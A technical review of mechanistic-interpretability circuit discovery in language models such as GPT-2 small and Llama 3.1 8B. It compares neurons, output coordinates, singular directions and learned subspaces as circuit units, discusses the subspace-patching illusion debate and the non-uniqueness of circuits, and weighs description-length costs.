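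### One MLP layer, two sets of axes

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and they measured the logit difference between the two forms. They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of prompts for finding circuits and 40 for testing them. A circuit consisted of the units with the highest attribution scores, counted separately at each token position. They set all other units of the same type to their mean values.

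The most informative comparison is between two ways of splitting an MLP layer, whose output is a sum over its neurons:

```
output = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + ... + h_n w_n
```

Here h_j is the activation of neuron j, and w_j is the direction that the neuron writes to the residual stream. In each layer of this model, the units can be the 14,336 activations h_j or the 4,096 coordinates of the output vector. Keeping every unit gives the original model with either choice. Replacing every unit with its mean also gives the same ablated model, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The two choices therefore share one faithfulness scale, and only circuits that keep some but not all of the units can differ.

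At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The factor was roughly the same in Gemma-2 2B. Activations also remained the sparsest unit in Llama in searches without counterfactual prompts, whether the circuits were tested with mean or zero ablation.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations have a privileged basis, meaning the architecture treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning a feature with a single neuron during training. The output vector goes into the residual stream, where any rotation of the axes would work equally well, so a feature can point in any direction.

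Suppose a neuron with an activation of 3 writes along (1, −1, 1, 1), and a later component reads along the same direction. The signal is 3 × 4 = 12. A circuit of activations needs one unit to keep all of it, while a circuit of output coordinates needs four, because each coordinate carries only 3. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, keeping 90 percent of a signal spread this evenly would take about 3,690 of them. Real directions are less even, and several neurons can share the same coordinates, so the actual ratio of coordinates to activations is smaller.

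The attribution scores fit this account. Scores for activations have a wider spread and more outliers, so fewer top units add up to the same total effect. The top-scoring output coordinates are also concentrated in the last two layers, while the top-scoring activations are spread throughout the model. But the account is still a hypothesis. A direct test would randomly rotate the 14,336 activations of each layer and repeat the search, which would remove the special axes while keeping the number of units the same. It would also test the simpler explanation that activations do better because there are 3.5 times as many of them to choose from.

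The hundredfold difference in size doesn't reflect a difference in mechanism, since both circuits describe the same layers of the same model doing the same task. If a new type of unit gives circuits 10 or 50 times smaller than an old one, it may only provide better axes for describing the same computation. The ratio depends as much on the baseline as on the new unit, and according to Arora and colleagues, earlier work usually compared sparse autoencoder features with MLP outputs, the weaker of the two baselines.

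### The search method changes the size too

With integrated gradients, the MLP activations still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features did. Arora and colleagues then switched to an attribution method called RelP. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP neuron's nonlinearity at the values they have on the current prompt. What remains is close to a linear model, and a single gradient through it gives the scores:

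```
score = (activation on prompt − activation on counterfactual) × gradient
```

RelP needs one backward pass, while the researchers used ten for integrated gradients. They changed only how they computed the scores, and they tested every circuit on the original model.

About 200 neurons were now enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap to autoencoder features closed. These neurons are about 0.04 percent of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, or less if each position counts separately. The researchers would have concluded from integrated gradients alone that neurons are a less compact unit than learned features, even though part of the difference came from the search method.

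The attribution method seems to matter less for large units. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on edges between whole heads and MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using the MIB benchmark. RelP's average CMD (the gap between the faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness) was 0.08, the same as for edge attribution patching, the simplest gradient method.

The count of 200 neurons leaves out the attention heads, which all kept running because the researchers ablated only MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues similarly left the MLP layers running when they tested their 26 heads. The circuit also has far more edges than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80 percent faithfulness. The near-perfect completeness may be easy to achieve, too. Mueller and colleagues left this kind of score out of their benchmark because one can ruin a model's performance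 without finding the whole circuit.

The neurons make some sense as parts of a mechanism. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences such as the one about the secretaries. At the subject and the word after it, they mostly found middle-layer neurons that respond to the noun's number. At the last word before the verb, they found late-layer neurons that respond to the verb's number. Much of this isn't clear from the automatic labels. The highest-scoring neuron at the subject has a label about the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), and only its strongest examples show that it responds to plural subjects in English. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

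### Pruning layers, heads and neurons together

Arora and colleagues compared small units with each other, whereas Haider and colleagues let one training run determine the unit size. They pruned nodes because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. The 55,296 neurons of GPT-2 small, counted as in the earlier table, would form about 1.5 billion pairs.

Each attention block (all the heads of one layer), MLP layer, head and neuron gets its own mask, which adds 55,465 trained numbers. The method works as follows:

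1. Draw each mask from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1 but still allows gradients to pass.
2. Use the mask to mix the node's activation on the original prompt with its activation on a corrupted prompt.
3. Adjust the masks to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, the right answer ahead by a set margin, and the expected number of open masks small. The researchers scale this last penalty separately for each level, so that thousands of neurons don't outweigh two dozen blocks.
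4. After training, round each mask to 0 or 1 and close everything inside a closed block or head.

The layer-by-layer counts in the paper's appendix show where the finer masks helped. The next table gives the share of small units that remained inside the heads and MLP layers that training kept.

| Task | Channels inside heads | Hidden neurons of MLP layers | Output coordinates of MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
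| IOI | 65% | 53% | 80% |
| Gendered pronouns | 61% | 36% | 55% |
| Greater-than | 76% | 18% | 33% |

In all three tasks, training removed a larger share of the hidden neurons than of the other two units. Only the hidden neurons have privileged axes, so this pattern agrees with Arora and colleagues' findings. But hidden neurons and output coordinates differ by less than a factor of two here, compared with a factor of 100 in their work. The gap may be smaller partly because a single training run masked both units at once, so neither had to perform the task alone. The separate penalties for each level could also contribute.

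Finer masks added little inside attention heads. On IOI, removing whole heads eliminated 76 percent of attention channels, and removing single channels raised that to 85 percent. Finer masks added more in the MLP layers of the greater-than circuit, where removing whole layers eliminated half of the hidden neurons and masking individual neurons raised that to 91 percent. Counting whole MLP layers would have overstated the circuit's size more than fivefold.

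The IOI circuit also differs from the published one. Training removed all attention in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, which hold 8 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues named, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. The circuit still favored the correct name on 95.8 percent of prompts. Haider and colleagues conclude that the task relies mainly on MLP layers. That may not be true of the full model, because the margin in the training goal rewards circuits that solve the task even if they do so differently from the full model.

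How node pruning compares with edge methods depends on the task. Even when Haider and colleagues counted every possible edge between surviving components, their greater-than circuit had only 0.8 percent of the edges, fewer than Edge Pruning kept at nearly the same KL divergence. On pronouns, node pruning kept 5.3 percent, about five times as many as Edge Pruning, and had a higher KL divergence. Edge Pruning also kept fewer edges and had a lower KL divergence on IOI.

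Small gaps in these figures mean little, since the appendix reports another IOI circuit from node pruning whose KL divergence is 0.64 instead of 0.47. The comparison also changes the training goal and the method along with the unit. A cleaner comparison would train the same masks twice, once with the neuron level and once without it.

### Why finer units can score worse

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to changing only the unit. Their library, CircuitKIT, can score either whole components or neurons with the same attribution method. They used it on the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B and kept the top 70 percent of units each time. They tested each circuit once with the units outside it replaced by counterfactual activations and once with them set to zero. Both scores are ratios, so 1 matches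 the full model.

| Unit | Attribution method | Units kept | Counterfactual test | Zero-ablation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head or MLP layer | Single gradient | 371 of 528 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Head or MLP layer | Integrated gradients | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Neuron | Single gradient | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Neuron | Integrated gradients | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

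Under zero ablation, the neuron circuits did worse than the component circuits with either method. The −0.35 means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, with a logit difference of −0.57 compared with 1.69 for the full model.

This can't mean that the mechanism consists of whole heads, because any circuit of whole components is also a circuit of all the neurons inside them. The best neuron circuit must therefore be at least as good as the best component circuit with the same number of neurons. If a search returns a worse neuron circuit, it either optimized poorly or optimized something other than what the test measures, and probably both happened.

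Seth and colleagues attribute the −0.35 to noisy gradients. Gradient estimates are less reliable for small units because a larger unit's score adds up many small ones, and their errors partly cancel. Suppose a head has 2,048 output coordinates that each contribute 1, and each estimate is off by about 10 in a random direction. A single coordinate's score is nearly useless, but the head's total is 2,048 with a typical error of 10 × √2048, or about 450, which is accurate enough to rank the head. Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging gradients over several points. The neuron circuit gained 0.59 from switching to them, while the component circuit gained only 0.13.

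The circuits found with integrated gradients scored a perfect 1.00 on the counterfactual test but 0.24 or 0.35 under zero ablation. Noise doesn't explain this gap, which probably comes from how these methods score coordinates. Like RelP, they multiply a gradient by the difference between two activations, so a coordinate with the same value on the original and the counterfactual prompt scores zero, and the search drops it first. Dropping it doesn't affect the counterfactual test, but zero ablation sets the coordinate to zero even if the model needs it on every prompt. A whole head will rarely score exactly zero, because at least some of its coordinates differ between the prompts, but a search over neurons can pick out the constant coordinates in every head and remove them all.

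The choice of axes may have made this worse. The total of 1,179,648 units matches a count of 2,048 output coordinates for each of the model's 512 heads and 8,192 hidden neurons for each of its 16 MLP layers. If so, 89 percent of the "neurons" are coordinates in the residual stream, which has no privileged axes. Each head would also be counted as 32 times as many units as its rank, because its internal width is only 64.

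The experiment used a single random seed, and the difference of 0.11 between the two best circuits is small compared with the effect of the search method. Seth and colleagues also ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, each using whole components as units and keeping the same share of them. The zero-ablation scores ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. The top 15 components for the method that scored 1.00 were 12 MLP layers and three heads that were not among those Wang and colleagues had identified.

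### Edges and neurons on one benchmark

MIB is the only one of these comparisons that puts different units on a common size scale, the weighted edge count. Mueller and colleagues ran two versions of attribution patching that differ only in what they score. One scores edges between whole components, and the other, listed in the results as a node method, scores single dimensions of each component's output. The table shows MIB's two summary scores, CMD, for which 0 is best, and CPR (the area under the faithfulness curve), for which higher is better.

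| Task and model | CMD, edges | CMD, neurons | CPR, edges | CPR, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Edges had a lower CMD than neurons in all 11 task-model combinations in MIB, averaging 0.08 against 0.39 for neurons and 0.72 for random edges. Integrated gradients improved the neuron average only to 0.32. By CPR, neurons were mostly no better than random edges, which score about 0.25. The exception is multiple choice, where neuron circuits found with integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method in both Gemma-2 2B (1.71) and Llama (1.87). These circuits boost the right answer well beyond the full model,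 so they contain parts that help with the task but reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor results to the way circuit size is measured, since keeping a node adds all its outgoing edges to the count. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing edges. If a later head uses its output, an edge circuit can connect the two through queries, keys and values with only 3 edges. For the same count, a neuron circuit could keep only five of the early head's 768 output dimensions, because each one goes to every later component. The rule is consistent, but it counts connections in the neuron circuit that the task may not use.

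The neuron rows also use the dimensions of output vectors, the choice that made circuits 100 times larger in the study of verb agreement. MIB's results are therefore weak evidence against hidden MLP neurons, and even weaker evidence against subspaces. They also don't show how neurons compare with whole components as nodes. Mueller and colleagues didn't run the node method on whole components, because a single component would exceed the budget at the smallest circuit sizes.

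The researchers also trained a small model to solve IOI with a known circuit, and measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. Attribution patching scored 0.73 on edges. On neurons it scored 0.30, which is worse than the 0.44 from random scores. Integrated gradients raised the neuron score to 0.62. The known circuit is a list of edges between components, so methods that score edges have an advantage.

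### The control a subspace would need

All four studies fix the model and the task, but each changes something besides the unit.

| Study | Also held fixed | Changed along with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Search, ablation, empty circuit | Number of units to choose from |
| Haider and colleagues | Test data | Training method and goal |
| Seth and colleagues | Search, ablation, share of units kept | Number of dimensions that the share stands for |
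| Mueller and colleagues | Ablation, size measure | Nodes in place of edges |

In each case, the model's architecture and weights determine the list of units before the search begins, and the researchers only choose from it. With a subspace, they also have to choose the directions. A better score could come from better directions or from the extra freedom to choose them, and none of these designs separates the two. Both these designs and the singular masks of Ahmad and colleagues lack a control that uses a second basis for the same space, with the same search, ablation and amount of training.

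The verb-agreement experiment would need only small changes to test singular directions. The SVD of an MLP output matrix also writes the layer's output as a sum of rank-1 terms, with 4,096 terms per layer instead of 14,336 neurons. The full and empty circuits would stay the same, so the comparison could include singular directions as a third set of units and randomly rotated directions as a fourth. The singular directions might do better than the rotated ones but still worse than the neurons, because the SVD does not account for the nonlinear function that makes the neurons' axes special.

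Learned subspaces are harder to control for. Choosing one neuron in a layer means picking from 14,336 options, while learning one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space means fitting 4,095 independent numbers to the task. In MIB's other track, distributed alignment search usually beat masks over plain dimensions, but it was the only one of the two that could rotate its directions. A fair control would give another set of directions the same freedom to fit the data.

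## Can a subspace pass the tests without being what the model uses?

A search that is free to choose its own directions can find one that changes the model's answer as predicted, even though the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network of three hidden units:

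```
hidden units:   (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)
output:         0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x
```

The network copies its input x to the output through h3. The unit h1 also varies with x but does not affect the output. h2 could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value (zero) for every input.

Now take the direction halfway between h1 and h2, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Run the network on the input 1, but replace the activation's value along v with its value for the input 5. The two activations differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and the patch spreads that difference equally over both units:

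```
before:   (1, 0, 1)    output 1
after:    (3, 2, 1)    output 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5
```

The output is now what input 5 would have produced. Patching either h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 1. Patching the mixture works because it uses the variation in the ignored unit to switch on the dormant one.

The direction v also gets perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness. Keeping only v from the input 1 and taking everything else from the input 5 gives (3, −2, 5) and an output of 1, so faithfulness is 1. Replacing v and keeping everything else gives an output of 5, so completeness is 0. The true route, h3, gets the same two scores, although it is perpendicular to v.

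Patching h1 and h2 together distinguishes them. The patch gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. If v carried the signal by itself, patching this larger subspace, which contains v, should have changed the output too.

### The same effect in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, the layer 8 MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little to the IOI task, because the signal about name order bypasses it in the residual stream, much as x bypasses h1 and h2. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output.

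Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction in these hidden neurons and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. A 100 percent reduction in the logit difference means that the right name no longer has a higher logit than the other name.

| What is patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
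|---|---|---|
| MLP: all hidden neurons | −8% | 0% |
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: trained direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like v. Patching it alone has a large effect, but the effect is much smaller when the part that the output matrix ignores is removed, and patching the whole layer has no effect in the expected direction. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in every version. Every part of the residual stream affects some later component, so the part removed here is the one that doesn't affect the three name movers' queries. The residual-stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most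 strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test prompts had different names, objects, places and templates from the training prompts. The effect was slightly stronger for 100-dimensional subspaces, so a larger subspace isn't necessarily safer.

The second case is factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, so that patching it would, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches often worked, but their effect disappeared when the researchers removed the ignored part. Patching the layer's whole hidden activation hardly changed the logits.

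This also helps explain an earlier finding that the editing method ROME, which changes a fact by adding a rank-1 term to an MLP output matrix, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with edits along a single direction. Without the ignored part, these edits scored less than 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. A successful rank-1 edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

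The researchers expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, because the two parts they require are usually present. The output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction must produce the signal that the later component reads. The hidden neurons also receive the signal from the stream, and the nonlinear function distorts it without erasing it, so some hidden direction that doesn't affect the layer's output will vary with the signal.

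### Is it really an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the label "illusion" and disputes both the evidence and the interpretation. Atticus Geiger helped develop DAS.

They argue that a patch that flips 4.2 percent of answers has failed to find anything. A large percentage reduction in logit difference can also mean little, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That isn't the case here, because the model's average logit difference of 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7 percent reduction would lower those odds to about 6 or 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share the signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer.

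The reply's own results support that point. Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and none of these directions flipped any answers. Even heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, which both belong to the published circuit, flipped fewer than 20 percent. They concluded that the signal is spread over many heads, not that the heads are irrelevant. By the same reasoning, flipping only 4.2 percent of answers doesn't rule out the MLP direction.

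Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to produce one particular answer, which many directions could do. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), accepts part of this criticism. It states that the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Geiger is a co-author of that version, but its main text doesn't discuss the reply.

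Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. They apply it to h3 in the toy network. The part of h3 that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so h3 looks illusory by this test even though it is the true route.

That result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Subspace patching normally uses a direction of length one, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the output becomes 5, so h3 passes. But v also passes, because this network has a single output and every direction has the same remainder once the ignored part is removed. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network at either length. The test is more informative for a real MLP layer, where the remainder can point in any of 768 dimensions.

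The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. The toy network's output can be written as x − x + x. On this reading, v carries one copy of the input, a second direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, cancels it, and h3 carries another copy. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about how the network represents its input, and no set of axes makes one reading more correct than the other.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that MLP 8 could contain two signals that cancel each other in the same way. They consider it unlikely for three reasons. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. If their argument is right, such directions should exist in every MLP layer along the route, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, which can't contain anything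 learned for the task.

The random-weight result is the most convincing of these. It shows that finding such a direction is no evidence that the layer learned something, though it doesn't prove that the direction in the trained layer is meaningless. Their position assumes that component boundaries are meaningful, since redrawing the axes across an MLP layer and the residual stream could make the illusory direction look like the natural one. Anyone using learned decompositions that ignore those boundaries can't rely on this defence.

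### What singular directions rule out

Suppose h1 and h2 form one layer and h3 is the residual stream that bypasses it. The layer's output weights are (0, 2), so their only direction with a nonzero singular value is h2. Patching h2 has no effect, so a search over singular directions correctly finds that this layer doesn't carry the signal. The search never tests v, because the SVD assigns a singular value of zero to any direction the matrix maps to zero.

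The same holds in GPT-2 small. The output matrix of an MLP layer has 768 singular terms, and none of them reads from the 2,304 ignored dimensions. DAS can combine all 3,072 dimensions freely, which allows the mixture. Ignored dimensions are less of a problem inside an attention head, because the head expands 64 numbers to 768 and normally loses no information.

But each SVD covers only one matrix, and later components can ignore things too. Suppose a layer has two singular terms that write equal amounts to the stream, and a later head reads the first minus the second:

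```
original prompt:         3 − 3 = 0
counterfactual prompt:   1 − 1 = 0
first term patched:      1 − 3 = −2
```

The layer normally contributes nothing to this head's input on either prompt, yet patching one singular term changes that input. The sum of the two terms varies but has no effect on the head, while their difference is dormant, meaning it would affect the head but normally doesn't vary. The first term is therefore again a mixture of both. Using singular directions removes the part that has no effect through their own matrix, but patching them can still activate a dormant effect later in the model.

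Researchers can also activate a dormant effect directly by giving a direction a value that no prompt would produce. Ahmad and colleagues may have done this when they multiplied the singular values of the gender directions by 5. Merullo and colleagues may also have done it with any edits along a singular direction that went beyond the range that real prompts cover.

### Fitting the test

Having more units to choose from makes it easier to find a set that passes the tests. GPT-2 small has 156 components, which allow 2^156 possible sets, while its 37,020 singular directions allow 2^37,020. Gradient training can move efficiently towards sets with low loss without searching them all. Edge circuits have nearly the same problem, since 32,491 edges allow 2^32,491 sets. A learned direction is even less constrained, because it can point anywhere.

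Testing a direction on new prompts can show whether it is overfitted to particular names or templates, but not whether it works through a route that the model doesn't normally use, because such a route may be available on every prompt. For example, the MLP 8 direction generalised to new names and templates, and v works for every pair of inputs.

More flexible maps, such as the non-linear projections in the 2025 shared task, need stricter controls. If a plain rotation can find name order in a layer with random weights, a trained non-linear map should be at least as able to construct the target variable itself. Running the same search on random weights gives a baseline, and only improvement over that baseline is evidence about what the model learned.

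### Different circuits with equally good scores

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for several circuits that do the same task. They used DiscoGP to learn which edges between whole components to keep, then repeated the search with a penalty on edges that an earlier circuit had used. They set everything outside each circuit to zero.

On IOI, the researchers found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though the researchers describe it as close to chance.

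Both circuits also passed a completeness test, because removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46 percent. This is strange if they are separate mechanisms, because removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's edges in place, and the second performs perfectly when it runs alone. Either the second circuit depends on some of the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the model interferes with it. Either way, a good completeness score doesn't mean that a circuit contains everything capable of doing the task.

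Twenty searches gave a similar picture:

| | Without the overlap penalty | With the overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that no single mechanism is responsible for the task. But the circuits overlap far more than random ones would, because they share a small core of edges even though they differ in nearly all the others. Twenty random selections of 987 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and they would cover about 15,000 different edges, more than twice as many as the searches did. The 11 edges that survived the penalty were enough to get more than 90 percent of the prompts right.

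The researchers reduced this core to three edges that still reach 86.7 percent accuracy. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to, and this may explain how so small a circuit can work. The head receives nothing through its queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every token so far. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more.

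In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and works against the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit solves the task with a shortcut that exists only because the rest of the model is set to zero. This shortcut would be a component-level counterpart of the patching illusion.

How much the circuits differ also depends on how strict the test is. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find IOI circuits that only had to give the right answer, the least similar pair shared 6 percent of their combined edges. When the circuits had to match the model's whole distribution of next tokens, the figure rose to 34 percent. They also ran ACDC, which removes edges one by one, and varied the order in which it visited the heads. With counterfactual activations, 29 percent of the edges found in any run appeared in all of them, compared with 4 percent with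 zero ablation. Many of the alternative circuits therefore pass an easy test but would fail a stricter one. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a stricter edge-level test on Pythia models and still found interchangeable circuits with different edges, so stricter tests may not rule out all the alternatives.

### Do finer units make it worse?

Chen and colleagues tested only edges between whole components, but their theoretical argument suggests that finer units should produce more alternatives. If the units' contributions to the answer roughly add up, different sets of units can have almost the same total. With 20 units that each contribute between 0 and 1, there are about a million possible sets, but their totals fall into only 2,000 intervals of width 0.01, an average of over 500 sets per interval. With 40 units, the average is about 275 million.

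The toy network is an exact example of this. If h1 and h2 form one component and h3 another, only h3 passes the faithfulness test. If directions inside components are also allowed, v passes too, so the answer is no longer unique even though the network hasn't changed.

Two things could offset this. Requiring a circuit to match the model's full output distribution on varied prompts rules out many sets of directions, and Ahmad and colleagues trained their masks with that kind of loss. A model may also concentrate a signal in a few directions, which every good circuit would then have to include. But Ahmad and colleagues' greater-than masks still show some arbitrariness, since training kept only one of two nearly equivalent directions in head 6.9. Keeping either one would give the same circuit at the level of heads. On balance, finer units should make circuits less unique under a fixed test.

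Researchers also need a different measure of overlap for learned subspaces. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both different from (1, 1) and (1, −1), but each pair spans the same plane. Comparing their spans avoids counting a change of axes as a different mechanism.

### Controls for subspace circuits

| Control | What it can detect | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same number | Effects that any subspace of that size would have | Merullo and colleagues; Franco and colleagues; Huang and Hahn |
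| Random or untrained weights | Directions that a search can find where nothing was learned | Makelov and colleagues, for one MLP layer |
| New prompts | Dependence on particular names or templates | Ahmad and colleagues; Makelov and colleagues |
| Patching the whole component | Directions that work only when separated from the rest | Makelov and colleagues |
| Ablating everything outside the circuit | Reliance on parts the circuit doesn't list | Ahmad and colleagues |
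| Repeated searches | Parts that depend on the starting point or the data | Bhaskar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, for edges |

Random directions need to match the circuit in location as well as number. Huang and Hahn gave their random rotation the same group sizes as the learned one, so group size can't explain its much lower score. They also tried the residual stream's original coordinates, which scored 0.21, no better than the random rotation. The sparsity that Franco and colleagues found in Pythia-160M's attention scores developed during training, which partly serves as a control against an untrained model. But neither that result nor their comparison with random signals shows whether the signals in a traced circuit are enough to produce the answer.

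Ahmad and colleagues have the opposite gap. They tested their masks on new prompts with most of the model's directions removed, but they don't report searching on random weights or repeating their searches. The toy direction v would pass both tests they ran. Their singular directions can't contain the part that their own matrix ignores, so the remaining risk comes from effects that cancel later in the model. A direct test for that risk would be to patch whole heads and MLP layers and check whether those holding the most important directions also change the answer.

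## Is a subspace circuit a shorter description?

So far the size of a circuit has been a count of units, but some units take much longer to specify than others. Picking one attention head out of 144 takes about 7 bits. Picking one singular direction out of 37,020 takes about 15, and writing out a learned direction number by number takes thousands. The minimum description length principle compares explanations in bits instead. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) attributes it to a 1978 paper by Rissanen and gives the two-part form:

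```
total cost = L(M) + L(D | M)
```

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has M. The best explanation has the lowest total, so an extra detail is worth stating only if it saves more bits in L(D | M) than it adds to L(M).

For a circuit, D can be the next tokens that the full model produces on a set of prompts. Encoding those tokens with the circuit's probabilities takes more bits than encoding them with the model's own. The average excess per prompt is the KL divergence, divided by 0.69 to convert it from nats to bits. Ahmad and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.21 for the IOI task, which is 0.30 bits per prompt, or 300 bits for 1,000 prompts and 300,000 bits for a million. An accurate circuit with a long description is therefore easier to justify when D covers many prompts.

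Counting units is only a stand-in for this total, even when all the units are of one kind. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives an example in which the two measures favour different encodings. A sparse autoencoder can represent two features, A and B, with one unit each, or with three units, for A alone, B alone and both together. Suppose each feature is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. The three-unit version is sparser, with 0.19 active units on average instead of 0.20, but encoding which units are active takes 0.95 bits with three units and 0.94 with two. The difference is tiny, but a researcher who minimised the number of active units would choose the longer description.

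### The cost of naming each circuit

Bit counts without a named source are original arithmetic. They assume a reader who already has GPT-2 small's weights and the replacement activations, and who can compute the SVD. For such a reader, naming a circuit means saying which of the possible selections it is:

```
26 of 144 heads:                      log2 C(144, 26)     ≈     95 bits
3,213 of 37,020 singular directions:  log2 C(37020, 3213) ≈ 15,750 bits
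```

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Specifying the subspace circuit takes about 165 times as many bits as specifying the component circuit, although the two contain nearly the same number of attention-sized directions. Stating where each head acts in a 16-token prompt would add 4 bits per head, or 104 bits in all.

The description can leave out the singular directions themselves, because the reader can compute them from the weights, but it must include their masks. Storing each mask as an 8-bit number adds 25,704 bits, more than naming the directions did, though a better code would use very few bits for the many masks close to 1.

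Learned directions take far more bits to describe than singular directions. One learned direction in a 768-dimensional residual stream takes 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, about 2,500 times the roughly 5 bits needed to name each singular direction in the IOI circuit. Even at 5 bits per number, it takes 3,840 bits. A learned basis makes more sense when many circuits share it, because researchers then describe the basis once and only name the directions each circuit uses.

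Despite its extra 15,655 bits, the subspace circuit gives a shorter total description if it is sufficiently more accurate than the head circuit. On 100,000 IOI prompts, this requires the head circuit's KL divergence to be above about 0.32, and on 1,000 prompts, above 11. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, so their results don't show which description is shorter.

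### The full model has the shortest name

This way of counting is flawed because "keep everything" takes no bits and gives a perfect score. Naming all 12 MLP layers also takes no bits, so the head circuit includes them without making its description longer. The length of a list of names measures how hard it is to select the parts, but not how much computation they contain.

The comparison changes if the reader doesn't have the weights, because the description must then include them. At 16 bits per weight, the 26 heads take about 82 million bits, and the 12 MLP layers that Wang and colleagues left running take another 906 million. The 3,213 singular directions take from 79 million bits (if they all belong to heads) to 197 million (if they all belong to MLP layers). These counts leave out biases and embeddings. The subspace circuit is then 5 to 12 times shorter than the head circuit as Wang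 and colleagues tested it.

This is the main objection to the 95-bit figure. Naming a head leaves its 129 directions unexplained, and a reader who wants to understand the computation still has to find out what they do. Let a be the average number of bits needed to explain one direction that a circuit keeps:

```
26 heads:                       95 +  3,354 a
26 heads and 12 MLP layers:     95 + 21,798 a
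singular directions:        15,750 +  3,213 a
```

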